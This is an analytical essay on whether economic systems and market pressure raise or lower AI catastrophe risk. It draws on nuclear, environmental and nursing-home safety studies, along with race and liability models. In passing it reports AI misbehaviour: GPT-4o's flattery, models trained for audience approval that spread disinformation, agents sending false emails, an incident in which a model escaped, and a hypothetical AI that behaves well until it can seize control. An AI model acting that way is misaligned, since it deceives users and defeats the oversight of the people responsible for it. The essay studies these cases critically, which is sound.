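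Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But it scored well on standard tests, the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI's required pre-release tests did not include one for flattery. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to let concerns about behaviour block future launches, even when users like the model.

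An engineer could give a complete account of the episode in terms of reward signals without explaining why OpenAI added the thumbs-up signal, or why users' approval outweighed experts' doubts. Commercial motives probably contributed to both, though a public broadcaster with a free chatbot might also have wanted to please its audience. The quick withdrawal is evidence that a company can correct such mistakes when outsiders notice them within days, but inner misalignment may produce no signs that anyone could notice.

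A controlled experiment gives better evidence that rewarding success changes behaviour. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real electronics products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version most of them preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's stated reasons.

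Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. A different AI model checked the results for misbehaviour. The results with text feedback follow.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Type of misbehaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
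| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The trained models also used more populist rhetoric in the election task and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often on social media. One sales pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing raised the number of dead from 78 to 80. The models did this despite instructions to be truthful.

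Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Llama's misleading sales pitches became 14% more common, which means about 3 more in every 1,000 pitches. A company that sent out 10 million pitches would still mislead about 32,000 more people. The link between success and dishonesty was also inconsistent. Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular, and Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while hardly winning any more customers.

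Real people confirmed part of the result, preferring the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). A company that trained its model this way could therefore expect to sell more.

El and Zou describe this as market pressure, but the cause is a reward for approval from people who can't check the facts. That reward can exist without a market, since a political campaign isn't a business and a state propaganda office could train a model on the same votes. Liability law could change the reward. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a penalty for each false claim, set at different levels to represent weaker and stronger consumer protection, and measure how much each level increases honesty. This would treat an economic rule as a variable in a technical experiment.

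AI agents can also misbehave in a market without any such training. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI agents ran competing businesses and emailed one another. Nobody prompted them to deceive, but 12.6% of their 2,583 emails were misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims. Agents were more likely to send misaligned emails when their stock was low and after they had received one. Model capability made no difference. A developer who tested the same model alone, with no stock to manage, would have missed this pattern.

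*Agent Bazaar* (2026) likewise found that more capable models were no better at avoiding market failures, such as price wars that ruin all the sellers. But the researchers trained a small model to avoid these failures, and it outperformed every leading model they tested. When it acted as one of the firms, it also helped competitors that had no such training. In this case a technical fix solved what looks like an economic problem.

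So's profit instruction made models more likely to dismiss a danger, and a small follow-up found a similar interaction. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the instruction raised the rate of dismissal by about 20 percentage points when the model reasoned for a short or normal time, but by only about 3 points when it reasoned for longer. The result is preliminary and the model is old. If it holds for newer models, the danger of a profit instruction depends on how long the model reasons, and longer reasoning costs more money.

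### Alignment that helps to sell AI

The alignment tax can be lower than LessWrong's best case of zero. It is negative if an aligned product is worth more than an unaligned one. The best-known alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is probably an example. RLHF rewards answers that people rate highly, and Christiano began to develop it in the mid-2010s, according to *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025). Earlier chatbots were often offensive. RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history, and ChatGPT's success drew huge amounts of money and talent into a race to build superintelligence.

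Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, concludes that work on alignment can increase existential risk. He calls this work "market-supplied safety" because customers and governments want well-behaved products, so companies will pay for it anyway. In his view, one more alignment researcher adds little safety and helps the companies go faster. Few people will pay for the kinds of safety that no company can sell, such as better governance and defences against engineered viruses.

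Nielsen also thinks that alignment is easy to undo. In one study he cites, the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful to someone making a pandemic virus. Armies and intelligence agencies will want AI that doesn't refuse. Nielsen thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence gives to whoever has it, whether or not the AI itself is under control. Safety is therefore a property of a system in a particular environment. He compares it to fire safety, which takes much more than safe matches.

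Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, agree that alignment methods have arguably been crucial to commercial success. They point out that advanced AI needs enormous investment, and that investors want to see products sell before they pay for the next model. If nobody could make AI behave well enough to sell, the money would run out. They discuss how safety work could also backfire by preventing small accidents that might have warned the public and persuaded it to support a ban.

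This is the most direct challenge to Christiano's division of labour. He hoped that engineers could lower the tax while other people got developers to accept it. If each reduction in the tax also speeds up the race, the engineers make the other group's work harder.

Nielsen's argument fits RLHF better than it fits alignment research in general. He doesn't estimate how much later the race would have started without RLHF. It might not have been much later, because companies had other reasons to make chatbots less offensive and would have looked for other methods. The market also supplies only the alignment that customers can see. Customers noticed when GPT-4o flattered them, but they would not notice a model that behaved perfectly while it waited for a chance to take control. A method for detecting such a model might do little for sales, in which case companies would not fund enough work on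 it.

Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected that if a single superintelligence ends up controlling the world, its alignment matters most. Nielsen replied that he also wants superintelligence to be aligned, but sees alignment as one part of making it safe, which will always attract plenty of workers. He compared a researcher who thinks only about alignment to a swimmer who decides that his arms are weak and spends all his time lifting weights. The comparison is fair only if alignment research is already making enough progress, and Pachocki's warning that alignment is still unsolved suggests that it isn't.

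### Easy or hard, patient or hurried

An example with invented numbers can show when it is a mistake to study the technical and economic problems separately. Suppose there is a 40% chance of catastrophe if developers release a superintelligence with no extra alignment work. Alignment work halves that chance every two months if the technical problem is easy, and every four years if it is hard. Developers do 12 months of this work before release in a patient economy, and two months in a hurried one.

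| | Patient economy | Hurried economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy problem** | 0.6% | 20% |
| **Hard problem** | 34% | 39% |

If the problem is hard, a technical researcher can ignore the difference between these two economies and misjudge the risk by only five percentage points, because ten more months are almost useless when the work takes decades. Developers would have to wait 20 years to bring the risk down to about 1%, which is closer to a ban than to an economic reform. This may be why people who think alignment is extremely hard are often impatient with arguments about capitalism.

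If the problem is easy, the same researcher would badly misjudge the risk. She might correctly report that a year's work is enough to make superintelligence safe, while the world faced a 20% chance of catastrophe, nearly all of it because nobody was willing to take the year.

Measuring the two effects one at a time and adding them up is also a mistake. Starting from a hard problem in a hurried economy, where the risk is 39%, patience alone lowers the risk by 5 percentage points and an easier problem alone lowers it by 19. Adding these suggests that both changes together would leave a risk of 15%. The true figure is 0.6%, because patience lowers the risk much more when the work goes quickly. The two effects can still be studied separately. One team can estimate how fast the work reduces the risk and another how long developers will wait, and anyone can then combine the two estimates correctly.

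Analysing the two problems separately stops working if a change in one changes the other. Suppose alignment is hard and developers are patient, so the risk is 34%. Researchers then discover a method that makes alignment work twice as fast, which would lower the risk to 28% if developers waited as long as before. But the method also makes AI much more profitable, a race begins, and developers now wait only two months. The risk rises to 38%. Nielsen fears this outcome, which requires a method that helps sales more than it helps safety. A breakthrough that made the hard problem easy would still lower the risk to 20%, even if it started the same race.

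Economic pressure could also change the technical difficulty. Developers in a hurried economy may choose designs that sell well but are hard to align, such as agents that act for long periods without supervision, or may train their models to please people who can't check the answers. If developers in a patient economy would choose designs that are easier to align, moving to such an economy would lower the risk from 39% to 0.6%. An analyst who assumed that the designs would stay the same would expect the risk to fall only to 34%, and would probably conclude that the economic system hardly matters.

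## Would a different economic system build AI more safely?

The patient economy in that example is imaginary, and critics of capitalism need a real example. When Lovely shared his 2024 essay online, one reader doubted that there was one. The Soviet Union wasn't capitalist, but it built nuclear and biological weapons, spent a larger share of its income on research in 1980 than the United States did, and had deadly accidents at Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl. The reader added that China's AI industry largely follows the priorities of the state, which wants AI for security and growth.

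Lovely replied that a company mainly pursues profit, while a government has to balance many aims. AI that replaces workers raises a company's profits. It may bring a government growth and military power, but it also threatens the government's stability and popular support. He thought governments were more likely than companies to pay to prevent a catastrophe, because companies can leave most of the damage to others. He did not claim to know what would happen under a completely different system, and he noted that the philosopher David Chalmers expected socialist societies to face strong pressure to build AGI too.

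Another participant, who mostly favours capitalism, thought it speeds up AI for a simpler reason. The owners of the computers that train AI receive the income from them, so they want to buy more. A central planner could decide to spend 20% of national income on computers, but the officials would gain little more from this than anyone else. The first reader accepted that capitalism is probably faster, but doubted that the difference was large enough to make the economic system useful for analysing existential risk.

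### How much of the loss a government counts

Lovely is right that a government has reason to count more of the damage than a company does, but it still counts only the harm to its own citizens. Suppose a country has 400 million of the world's 8 billion people, and its government values each citizen's life at $1 million. The government would count extinction as a loss of $400 trillion. If building a superintelligence first were worth $4 trillion to the country, the government would accept a risk of extinction of up to 1%. Humanity would lose $8,000 trillion at the same value per life, so it should accept a risk of at most 0.05%, even if the country's gain cost nobody else anything.

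This government is 20 times too reckless, though it is more careful than the company in the earlier example, which would have accepted a risk of 1 in 12. This government also cares about all its citizens equally, which many governments don't. A dictator who expected to die if a rival state won the race might accept almost any risk.

### Accidents without shareholders

In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, who later helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without one. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such weapons seven years earlier. Its government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

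Secrecy also contributed to the Chernobyl disaster. By 1983 Soviet engineers knew that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power of this type of reactor, but nobody fixed the fault or properly warned the operators. In April 1986 the operators ran a test with the reactor in an unstable state. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, which inserted the control rods, the reactor exploded.

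Private companies have had serious nuclear accidents too. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* discusses Chernobyl together with Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and Fukushima in Japan, both of which were run by private utilities. The accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island began inside the plants and human error made them worse, while an earthquake and tsunami caused the one at Fukushima. But Fukushima's owner had estimated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, and it still hadn't built defences against one that high when the tsunami came in 2011. After such accidents, people in other countries often say "we don't build our reactors that way", and defenders of capitalism and of socialism can be just as quick to dismiss each other's disasters.

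Three accidents are far too few to compare two economic systems. The reactors also differed in design. Three Mile Island had a strong containment building that kept in most of the radiation, and Chernobyl had nothing equivalent. The Soviet Union combined state ownership with dictatorship, secrecy and an arms race, so its record can't show what state ownership does by itself. That record is even weaker evidence about the democratic post-growth economy that O'Neill and colleagues want, which no country has tried. It does show that removing the profit motive isn't enough to make people careful with dangerous technology.

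The closest precedent for a decision about superintelligence comes from a government project in a capitalist country. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it almost certainly would not, and the United States tested the bomb in July 1945. The scientists deserve credit for checking, but a small group decided in secret on behalf of everyone on Earth.

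The project began out of fear of a German bomb, but Germany surrendered about two months before the test. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, when it became clear that the Germans were not close to a bomb, but nearly everyone else stayed. The war with Japan gave them a reason to continue, though not the one that had persuaded many of them to join. A state project can therefore continue after the race that justified it has ended.

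### How China directs its AI investment

China is a more relevant case because it is building advanced AI now. In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) notes that observers often describe the country's approach as frugal innovation, self-reliance or state control. Yu's own description, in the subtitle, is "Infrastructural Statecraft, Managed Pluralism", which fits a system where the state plans much of the infrastructure and many companies compete to use it.

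*China’s Ambitious Plan to Quadruple AI Computing Capacity by 2030* (China Money Network, 2026) describes a target that would require capacity to grow about 41% a year if it took four years. *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, describes a project to unify the country's computers so that using AI becomes as easy as flipping a light switch. The Chinese state also finances companies directly. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state money is changing how Chinese technology companies get funding and has started a debate about how to balance risk and innovation.

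A state with this much influence could in principle slow companies down, and it can overrule them. ChinaTechNews' *China's Resolve in the AI Race* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators demanded the reversal of Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus. But the investment plans point towards more computing power.

Investment figures partly support the view that private ownership speeds up the accumulation of computers. ChinaTechNews cites an estimate that private investment in AI is about 23 times higher in the United States than in mainland China, where companies struggle to raise money from outside the state. But the comparison leaves out state money, and the United States has other advantages, including better chips.

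The claim that officials have only weak incentives to buy computers looks doubtful. Officials may not own the computers, but a big project can help their careers. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* reports a forecast that Chinese AI investment will grow by 103% in 2026, although AI models bring in only $10.7 billion in revenue. A Communist Party publication has warned about data centres without enough demand. American companies are also spending far ahead of their revenue.

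In a reply to readers, Lovely said he had seen claims that the Chinese Communist Party was less interested in AGI than in narrower uses of AI, such as facial recognition, that could help it stay in power. ChinaTechNews still describes a similar difference, with American companies focusing on advanced models and China on using AI throughout its industries. That could make China's approach safer, because a factory can use AI without anyone trying to build a superintelligence. But a country short of the best chips would have reason to focus on practical uses under any economic system.

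None of these figures measure safety. In the AI Safety Index, the Chinese companies scored about as badly as Meta and xAI. Chinese developers compete for customers and answer to a state that wants to catch up, so they may face both commercial and political pressure.

Even if private ownership brings powerful AI sooner, the extra speed is dangerous only if it leaves less time for useful work, such as alignment research. Suppose that dangerous AI needs 16 times today's computing power, and that computing power doubles every six months in a private economy and every year in a state-run one. The private economy gets there in two years and the state-run one in four. If alignment takes three years of research, the research is finished in time only in the state-run economy. But the state-run economy's slower pace doesn't help if both economies exist, because the private one still builds dangerous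 AI after two years.

### Reactors that lose money when they stop

Evidence about ownership and safety is better in other industries, where researchers can compare many similar organisations. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Some people feared the new owners would neglect safety for a quick profit.

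Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, compared how safety changed at these reactors with how it changed at the others. For example, if unplanned shutdowns fell from 10 to 6 at the reactors that changed hands and from 10 to 8 at the rest, the estimated effect of the transfers would be two fewer shutdowns. The remaining drop would reflect industry-wide improvements.

Safety seems to have improved. The transfers reduced the expected number of unplanned shutdowns and power changes by 17%, fires by 46% and serious enforcement actions by 35%. Workers' combined exposure to radiation fell by 25%. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but Hausman could rule out even a moderate increase. The reactors also produced more electricity, which would normally create more chances for something to go wrong.

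Profit probably helped because an unsafe reactor has to shut down. Running a nuclear plant cost about 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 4.05 cents for a fossil-fuel steam plant. At an electricity price of 5 cents, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would lose about $680,000 in operating profit for each day it was shut. Under the old rules, a utility could pass much of that loss on to its customers, but the new owners had to bear it themselves.

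Later research weakens the result. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrects problems with the data and methods in studies of this kind and finds much smaller effects on unplanned shutdowns. The effect is no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 are excluded. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, studied reliability instead of safety and found that market reforms were associated with large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada, but modest gains or none elsewhere. The transfers probably didn't make American reactors more dangerous in ordinary operation, but it is less certain that they improved safety.

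The study examines a change in exposure to the market, not a change from public to private ownership, because investors already owned the utilities that gave up the reactors.

Hausman also could not measure the risk of a meltdown. American law limits what nuclear companies must pay after an accident. In 2010, a plant's own insurance and the industry's shared fund would have covered about $12 billion, or 6% of the damage from a $200 billion disaster. In a later summary, Hausman (2014) stressed that reactors still need strict regulation. The improvement relied on a regulator that could close unsafe plants. An owner who expected to close a plant soon might skip repairs.

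Both conditions are hard to meet in AI. When OpenAI paused training after an escape, it kept selling ChatGPT, so the incident cost it much less than a shutdown costs a reactor's owner. And an executive who expects superintelligence to make money obsolete has little reason to protect future profits. Market pressure would be more likely to make AI companies careful if a regulator could stop their sales after a serious incident.

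### When the government regulates itself

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, did compare public and private owners. They examined how often 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals broke American clean-air rules between 2000 and 2011, and how often 4,277 water utilities broke drinking-water rules between 2010 and 2013. They adjusted for differences such as the size of the facility and the poverty of the surrounding area. Public facilities did worse on all four measures:

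| Type of violation | Increase under public ownership, relative to the average |
|---|---|
| Any breach of clean-air rules | 9% |
| Serious breach of clean-air rules | 20% |
| Unsafe or improperly treated drinking water | 14% |
| Failure to test water or report results properly | 29% |

Regulators were also about 20% less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that broke the clean-air rules than a private one. They seemed less likely to take formal action against public water utilities too, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

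Konisky and Teodoro explain this partly by how public and private owners pay for safety. A private company can often recover the cost of new equipment through its prices, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to approve the spending. Punishment is also less effective against a public body, because a fine takes money from the public the regulator is supposed to protect, and nobody can close a town's only water supply.

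Public bodies can also appeal to politicians. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish. Congress then exempted the dam from the law.

The differences are small in absolute terms. Public ownership raised the chance of breaking clean-air rules in a given year by about 1 percentage point. When the researchers included every type of large facility, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Public hospitals and utilities may also have harder jobs, because they often serve people private companies turn away. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky himself warned against simplistic conclusions.

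The explanation probably applies more strongly to AI than the percentages do. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the environmental regulator could hardly shut down the US Navy. A regulator would have the same difficulty with a state AI laboratory that the armed forces relied on. The laboratory could also claim secrecy, which a water company can't. Lovely expects governments to take external harm more seriously than companies do, but a government that both runs and regulates an AI laboratory may be lenient with it.

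### Nursing homes under private equity

The strongest evidence that the pursuit of profit can kill people comes from American nursing homes. Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to make them more profitable within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers 4.2 million short-stay patients and about 12,400 for-profit homes, including 1,674 that private equity firms bought, between 2000 and 2017.

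A simple comparison of homes before and after purchase suggested that deaths during the stay and the next 90 days rose by about 2%. But the new owners had also begun to admit healthier patients, which hid some of the harm. To correct for this, the researchers relied on patients' tendency to choose a home near where they live. Whether the nearest home belongs to a private equity firm has little to do with how ill a patient is, so distance sorts patients between the two kinds of home somewhat randomly. The researchers estimated that going to a private equity home raised the death rate by 11%. If 15 in every 100 patients would have died anyway, that is between one and two extra deaths.

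After the purchases, nursing assistants, who provide most of the care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. But the homes hired more registered nurses, who handle the more medical tasks, and seem to have maintained the quality of care for the sickest patients. Relatively healthy patients suffered most of the harm. Interest payments more than tripled.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that private equity firms don't choose homes at random, so other homes might have responded differently. Earlier studies had found little effect on quality, though most were smaller and none had looked at deaths nationwide. All the homes were for-profit before the firms bought them, so the study compares stronger and weaker pressure for profit and doesn't show that public homes would have done better.

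Profit affected reactors and nursing homes so differently partly because a reactor's owner loses money as soon as the reactor stops, while a nursing home can keep its income as its care gets worse. The government provides about 75% of the average home's revenue, and patients give little attention to quality ratings. AI resembles each industry in some ways. Customers will soon notice if an agent can't finish its work, but they can't tell whether its developer did enough to prevent an AI takeover.

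### Is any competition enough?

Many people who worry about AI think critics of capitalism have identified one example of a more general problem. Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* describes situations in which competition forces everyone to sacrifice something they value, until they are all worse off and nobody is ahead.

One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them makes any money. A filter that costs $300 a month stops one farm's waste. If everyone uses a filter, each farm earns $700. But a farmer who switches his off earns $999, while the others earn $699. The others have the same reason to switch theirs off, and eventually everyone earns nothing again.

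A thousand workers' cooperatives would be as tempted to switch off their filters as a thousand private companies. A single owner of all the farms, whether a state or a billionaire, would keep the filters on because each one costs $300 and saves the owner $1,000. A thousand private farmers would also keep them on if an inspector could fine each of them $300 a month for switching off a filter, since they gain only $299 by doing so.

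This is a good objection to anyone who blames capitalism alone, but it can be applied too broadly. In one online argument, a writer claimed that competition makes alignment impossible because careful developers will always lose to careless ones. A critic replied that even a communist world government would have this problem, since its researchers and leaders would compete for resources and prestige. That is probably true, but rivalry over a promotion is weaker than rivalry over a market worth trillions of dollars. An economic system that weakened competition or rewarded something else could greatly reduce the risk, even if it couldn't end competition.

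Competition also doesn't always reward recklessness. Another participant pointed out that nobody wants an AI they can't control, so developers have a competitive reason to work on control. Someone else asked why chief executives don't poison their staff to please shareholders, if competition can make people do anything. He thought AI developers race only because they don't believe the race is suicidal. The first writer answered that companies could cause extinction without choosing it, since each shortcut improves a company's position and seems survivable. If so, better evidence of the danger would slow the race even under capitalism, provided it persuaded developers before they took the fatal shortcut.

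The cases in this section are also evidence that competition doesn't cause every safety failure. Chernobyl was not at risk of losing customers to a competitor. An earlier study of nursing homes, which Gupta and colleagues cite, found that private equity owners provided more nursing where homes faced strong competition and less where they didn't. Competition can protect people when they can judge what they are getting and go elsewhere.

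Alexander's own solution was a single guardian, probably a superintelligence that shares human values, with enough power to stop destructive competition everywhere. People would have to solve alignment first, and nobody could correct the guardian if they got it wrong.

### Uber, Theranos and the record of markets

Part of the dispute is about whether private companies deserve trust. In a 2023 New York Times essay, available in part from DT Next as *The true threat of Artificial Intelligence*, the writer Evgeny Morozov argued that the real risks of AGI are political and that taming rebellious machines won't remove them. He sees the rush to build AGI as allied with neoliberalism. In his view, both rest on the beliefs that private companies outperform public ones, that people should adapt to social problems instead of solving them, and that efficiency matters more than other social goals.

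Morozov's main example is Uber, which offered cheap rides while investors covered its losses, then raised prices when they wanted a return. People who had come to rely on Uber instead of buses had to pay more. He expects AGI companies to do the same to hospitals, police forces and government departments. He also mentions Theranos, whose blood-testing technology never worked, to show that a company can harm people with technology that doesn't exist.

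Walter Donway replied on Econlib, a free-market website, that a few recent failures are weak evidence about an economic system, and that private enterprise has also provided transport, food, housing and medicines on a scale no earlier society had managed. He blames the financial crisis of 2008 on cheap money and government support for bad mortgages, whereas Morozov points to critics who blame neoliberalism. He adds that in a free market, no AI company can force its technology on anyone.

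Donway is right that Morozov's examples are too selective to judge capitalism by, but Donway's own list has a similar weakness as a guide to existential risk. An economic system could have an excellent record of a thousand useful inventions and then produce one that killed everybody. The freedom to refuse a product also doesn't protect people from someone else's purchase, so a person who had never used AI would still die in an AI catastrophe.

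Morozov's argument doesn't show that a public developer would be safer either. A hospital that depended on a state-owned AI could suffer when the state cut its budget, much as Uber's passengers suffered when investors wanted their money back. Neither writer says much about extinction. Morozov uses "existential threat" mainly for damage to public institutions, and Donway defends markets against the charge that they cause it.

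### From common accidents to a single catastrophe

Studies of reactors, water utilities and nursing homes rely on events that happen often enough to count. This is a serious limitation for AI, because the owner with fewer small accidents may not be the one less likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that private AI laboratories have 10 minor incidents a year and a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, while public ones have 15 incidents and a 0.5% chance. After ten years, there is an 86% chance that neither group has caused a catastrophe. Someone comparing their records would then conclude that the private laboratories were safer, although they were twice as likely to cause a catastrophe each year.

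Regulators also know much more about reactors and drinking water than about AI. An inspector can measure the lead in a glass of water, but no test can yet show that a superintelligence is safe. The effects of ownership in industries with clear standards may therefore not carry over to AI. Nursing homes and water utilities also don't compete with foreign rivals for military power, so these studies can't show how a public owner would behave under that pressure.

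For AI too, it probably matters who can stop an unsafe project and what its managers lose when that happens. A regulator could close the American reactors, and their new owners lost money every day the reactors were closed. The Soviet weapons laboratory had no independent regulator, and its managers answered to a state that wanted the weapons. A privately owned AI laboratory could resemble either case. If a government owned the laboratory, an independent regulator would need the power to overrule that government, which is hardest to arrange when the government believes it is losing a race.

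## Which remedies change the economic system, and which work within it?

In the earlier testing example, a patient public owner tested for five months instead of two. A private company would also test for five months if it had to pay for all $100 billion of the damage, because it would then face the same costs and benefits. Changing the owner and changing liability law can therefore have the same effect in a risk model. In practice they can fail differently, since a court may never collect the money and a government may not be patient.

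### Changing what the economy rewards

The post-growth roadmap of O'Neill and colleagues contains measures of very different sizes. A country could adopt two of the smaller ones, a Pigouvian tax and a resource cap, and still be capitalist. A Pigouvian tax charges companies for the harm they do to others, and would make data centres pay for their environmental damage. A resource cap is a physical limit on the use of energy or materials. For AI, this could be a limit on data centres' electricity or a "compute budget", a ceiling on the computing that developers may use.

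Other parts of the roadmap would change who controls AI. O'Neill and colleagues suggest turning the core AI laboratories into nonprofits with collective ownership and governing AI as a global commons. They borrow the idea of polycentric governance from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities share resources such as fisheries. Under this approach, many overlapping bodies govern a resource, instead of a single central authority or the market.

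In the race model, a nonprofit that cared only about a good outcome would have an enmity close to zero, because it wouldn't mind who won. But OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised to help a careful rival, and it still needed billions from investors. Converting the laboratories into nonprofits would work only if it covered every serious competitor, or if somebody else paid for the computers. Ostrom's approach has a different weakness, which is that nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it, whereas a village can punish a fisherman who overfishes and let the fish recover.

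In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo proposes to change which companies grow by using the "common good balance sheet", an idea from the writer Christian Felber. Each company reports indicators of its social and environmental performance, which independent auditors ideally check. Customers, lenders and governments can then favour companies with good scores. Pueyo suggests adding an indicator of how dangerous a company's software is.

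If a company with $50 billion of debt paid 5% interest with a good score and 7% with a bad one, the good score would save it $1 billion a year, enough to pay for six months of testing at $150 million a month. But the score would be hard to make reliable. Pueyo himself quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that regulating AI means dealing with "a bewildering variety of software that we cannot yet describe". A company that fills in its own balance sheet would also have a strong incentive to describe its software as harmless.

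Neither proposal requires a fully planned economy. O'Neill and colleagues do speculate that a future AGI could work out what people need and offer voters a choice of plans, which might overcome the old objection that central planning is too complicated. But this reform would need AGI to exist already, so it couldn't make building AGI safer.

### Ten doublings in three years

The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system can complete in half of its attempts. O'Neill and colleagues had used an older estimate of seven months. Over three years, time horizons would grow about 35-fold at the older rate and about 1,000-fold at the newer one.

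METR's tasks are mostly about software, and the trend may not last three years. Even so, few countries seem likely to adopt a job guarantee, maximum incomes and direct democracy in that time. Economic systems have occasionally changed quickly. Communist governments across Eastern Europe fell within months in 1989, and Russia privatised much of its industry in the few years after the Soviet Union collapsed. But people rarely get to plan such changes carefully, and a country going through one would be poorly placed to supervise a superintelligence.

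Pueyo accepts a version of this objection. He warns that as societies come to depend on automated companies, they may pass a point of no return, possibly well before superintelligence, after which his reforms could not succeed. So the objection is strong against relying on the whole roadmap to prevent a catastrophe soon, but much weaker against individual measures such as a tax on data centres, which a legislature could pass in a year.

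A government could also take over a few AI laboratories without transforming the rest of the economy. The United States did something similar in 1946, when the Atomic Energy Act gave a government commission ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it, while almost everything else stayed in private hands.

O'Neill and colleagues see a strong argument for nationalising AI development. They quote former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, who finds it insane that the US government would "let a random SF startup develop superintelligence". A government that merged the laboratories could end the race between them, and it would take more of the possible damage into account than the laboratories' shareholders do. It could seize the computers and the models, but it couldn't make the researchers stay.

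But states race too. The 1946 act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb. In January 1947, Britain decided to build its own bomb.

The race model gives a rough idea of when nationalisation would help. If five American companies and one Chinese developer know nothing about anyone's capability, with an enmity of 0.3 and μ at 1, the risk of disaster is 44%. If the United States merged its five companies, leaving two teams, the risk would fall to zero at the same enmity. But two governments may dislike losing to each other much more than companies do, and at an enmity of 1 the risk would rise to 50%. In this example, nationalisation makes the race more dangerous only if enmity rises above 0.9, which doesn't seem impossible for two nuclear powers.

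Even a successful merger would concentrate power. A president who controlled the only laboratory might not need to win another election. The legislature and the courts could each have a veto over how the laboratory uses its models, but they would need them before the laboratory had anything worth seizing. I am wary of any plan that postpones the vetoes.

### An international laboratory

O'Neill and colleagues suggest an institution based on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that twelve countries founded in 1954. If all the major powers shared one laboratory, there would be no race in the model. Sharing it would also spread control among governments, which partly addresses the worry about concentrated power.

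CERN is a poor model for an international laboratory that builds superintelligence, though it is an encouraging example of scientific cooperation. CERN publishes its results and does no military work, whereas a superintelligence laboratory could hardly publish everything, and every member's armed forces would want what it built. The closer precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, a United States proposal for an international authority to control atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected.

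The politics look no easier now. In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General called for a global system to govern AI, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the two countries moved further apart that summer. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) had already presented "the rejection of global governance" as part of American policy. A laboratory shared only by the United States and its allies would be easier to set up, but China would still be racing against it.

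### Liability, licences and windfalls

Other proposals leave the companies in private hands and change their incentives. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it was careful, and punitive damages, which exceed the harm in the case. In a risk model, both raise the share of the damage that the company bears.

Punitive damages could partly make up for a company's inability to pay for a disaster that would bankrupt it. Suppose a release has a 10% chance of causing a small accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss from the disaster is $5 billion. If courts added $50 billion in punitive damages for every small accident, the company's expected payments for small accidents would rise by the same $5 billion, and a company worth $500 billion could pay the damages.

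This method can't cover extinction. If the lives of everyone on Earth are valued at $8,000 trillion, courts would have to charge $80 trillion for each small accident. The method also fails if the first accident is the fatal one, as it might be with an AI that behaves well until it can take control.

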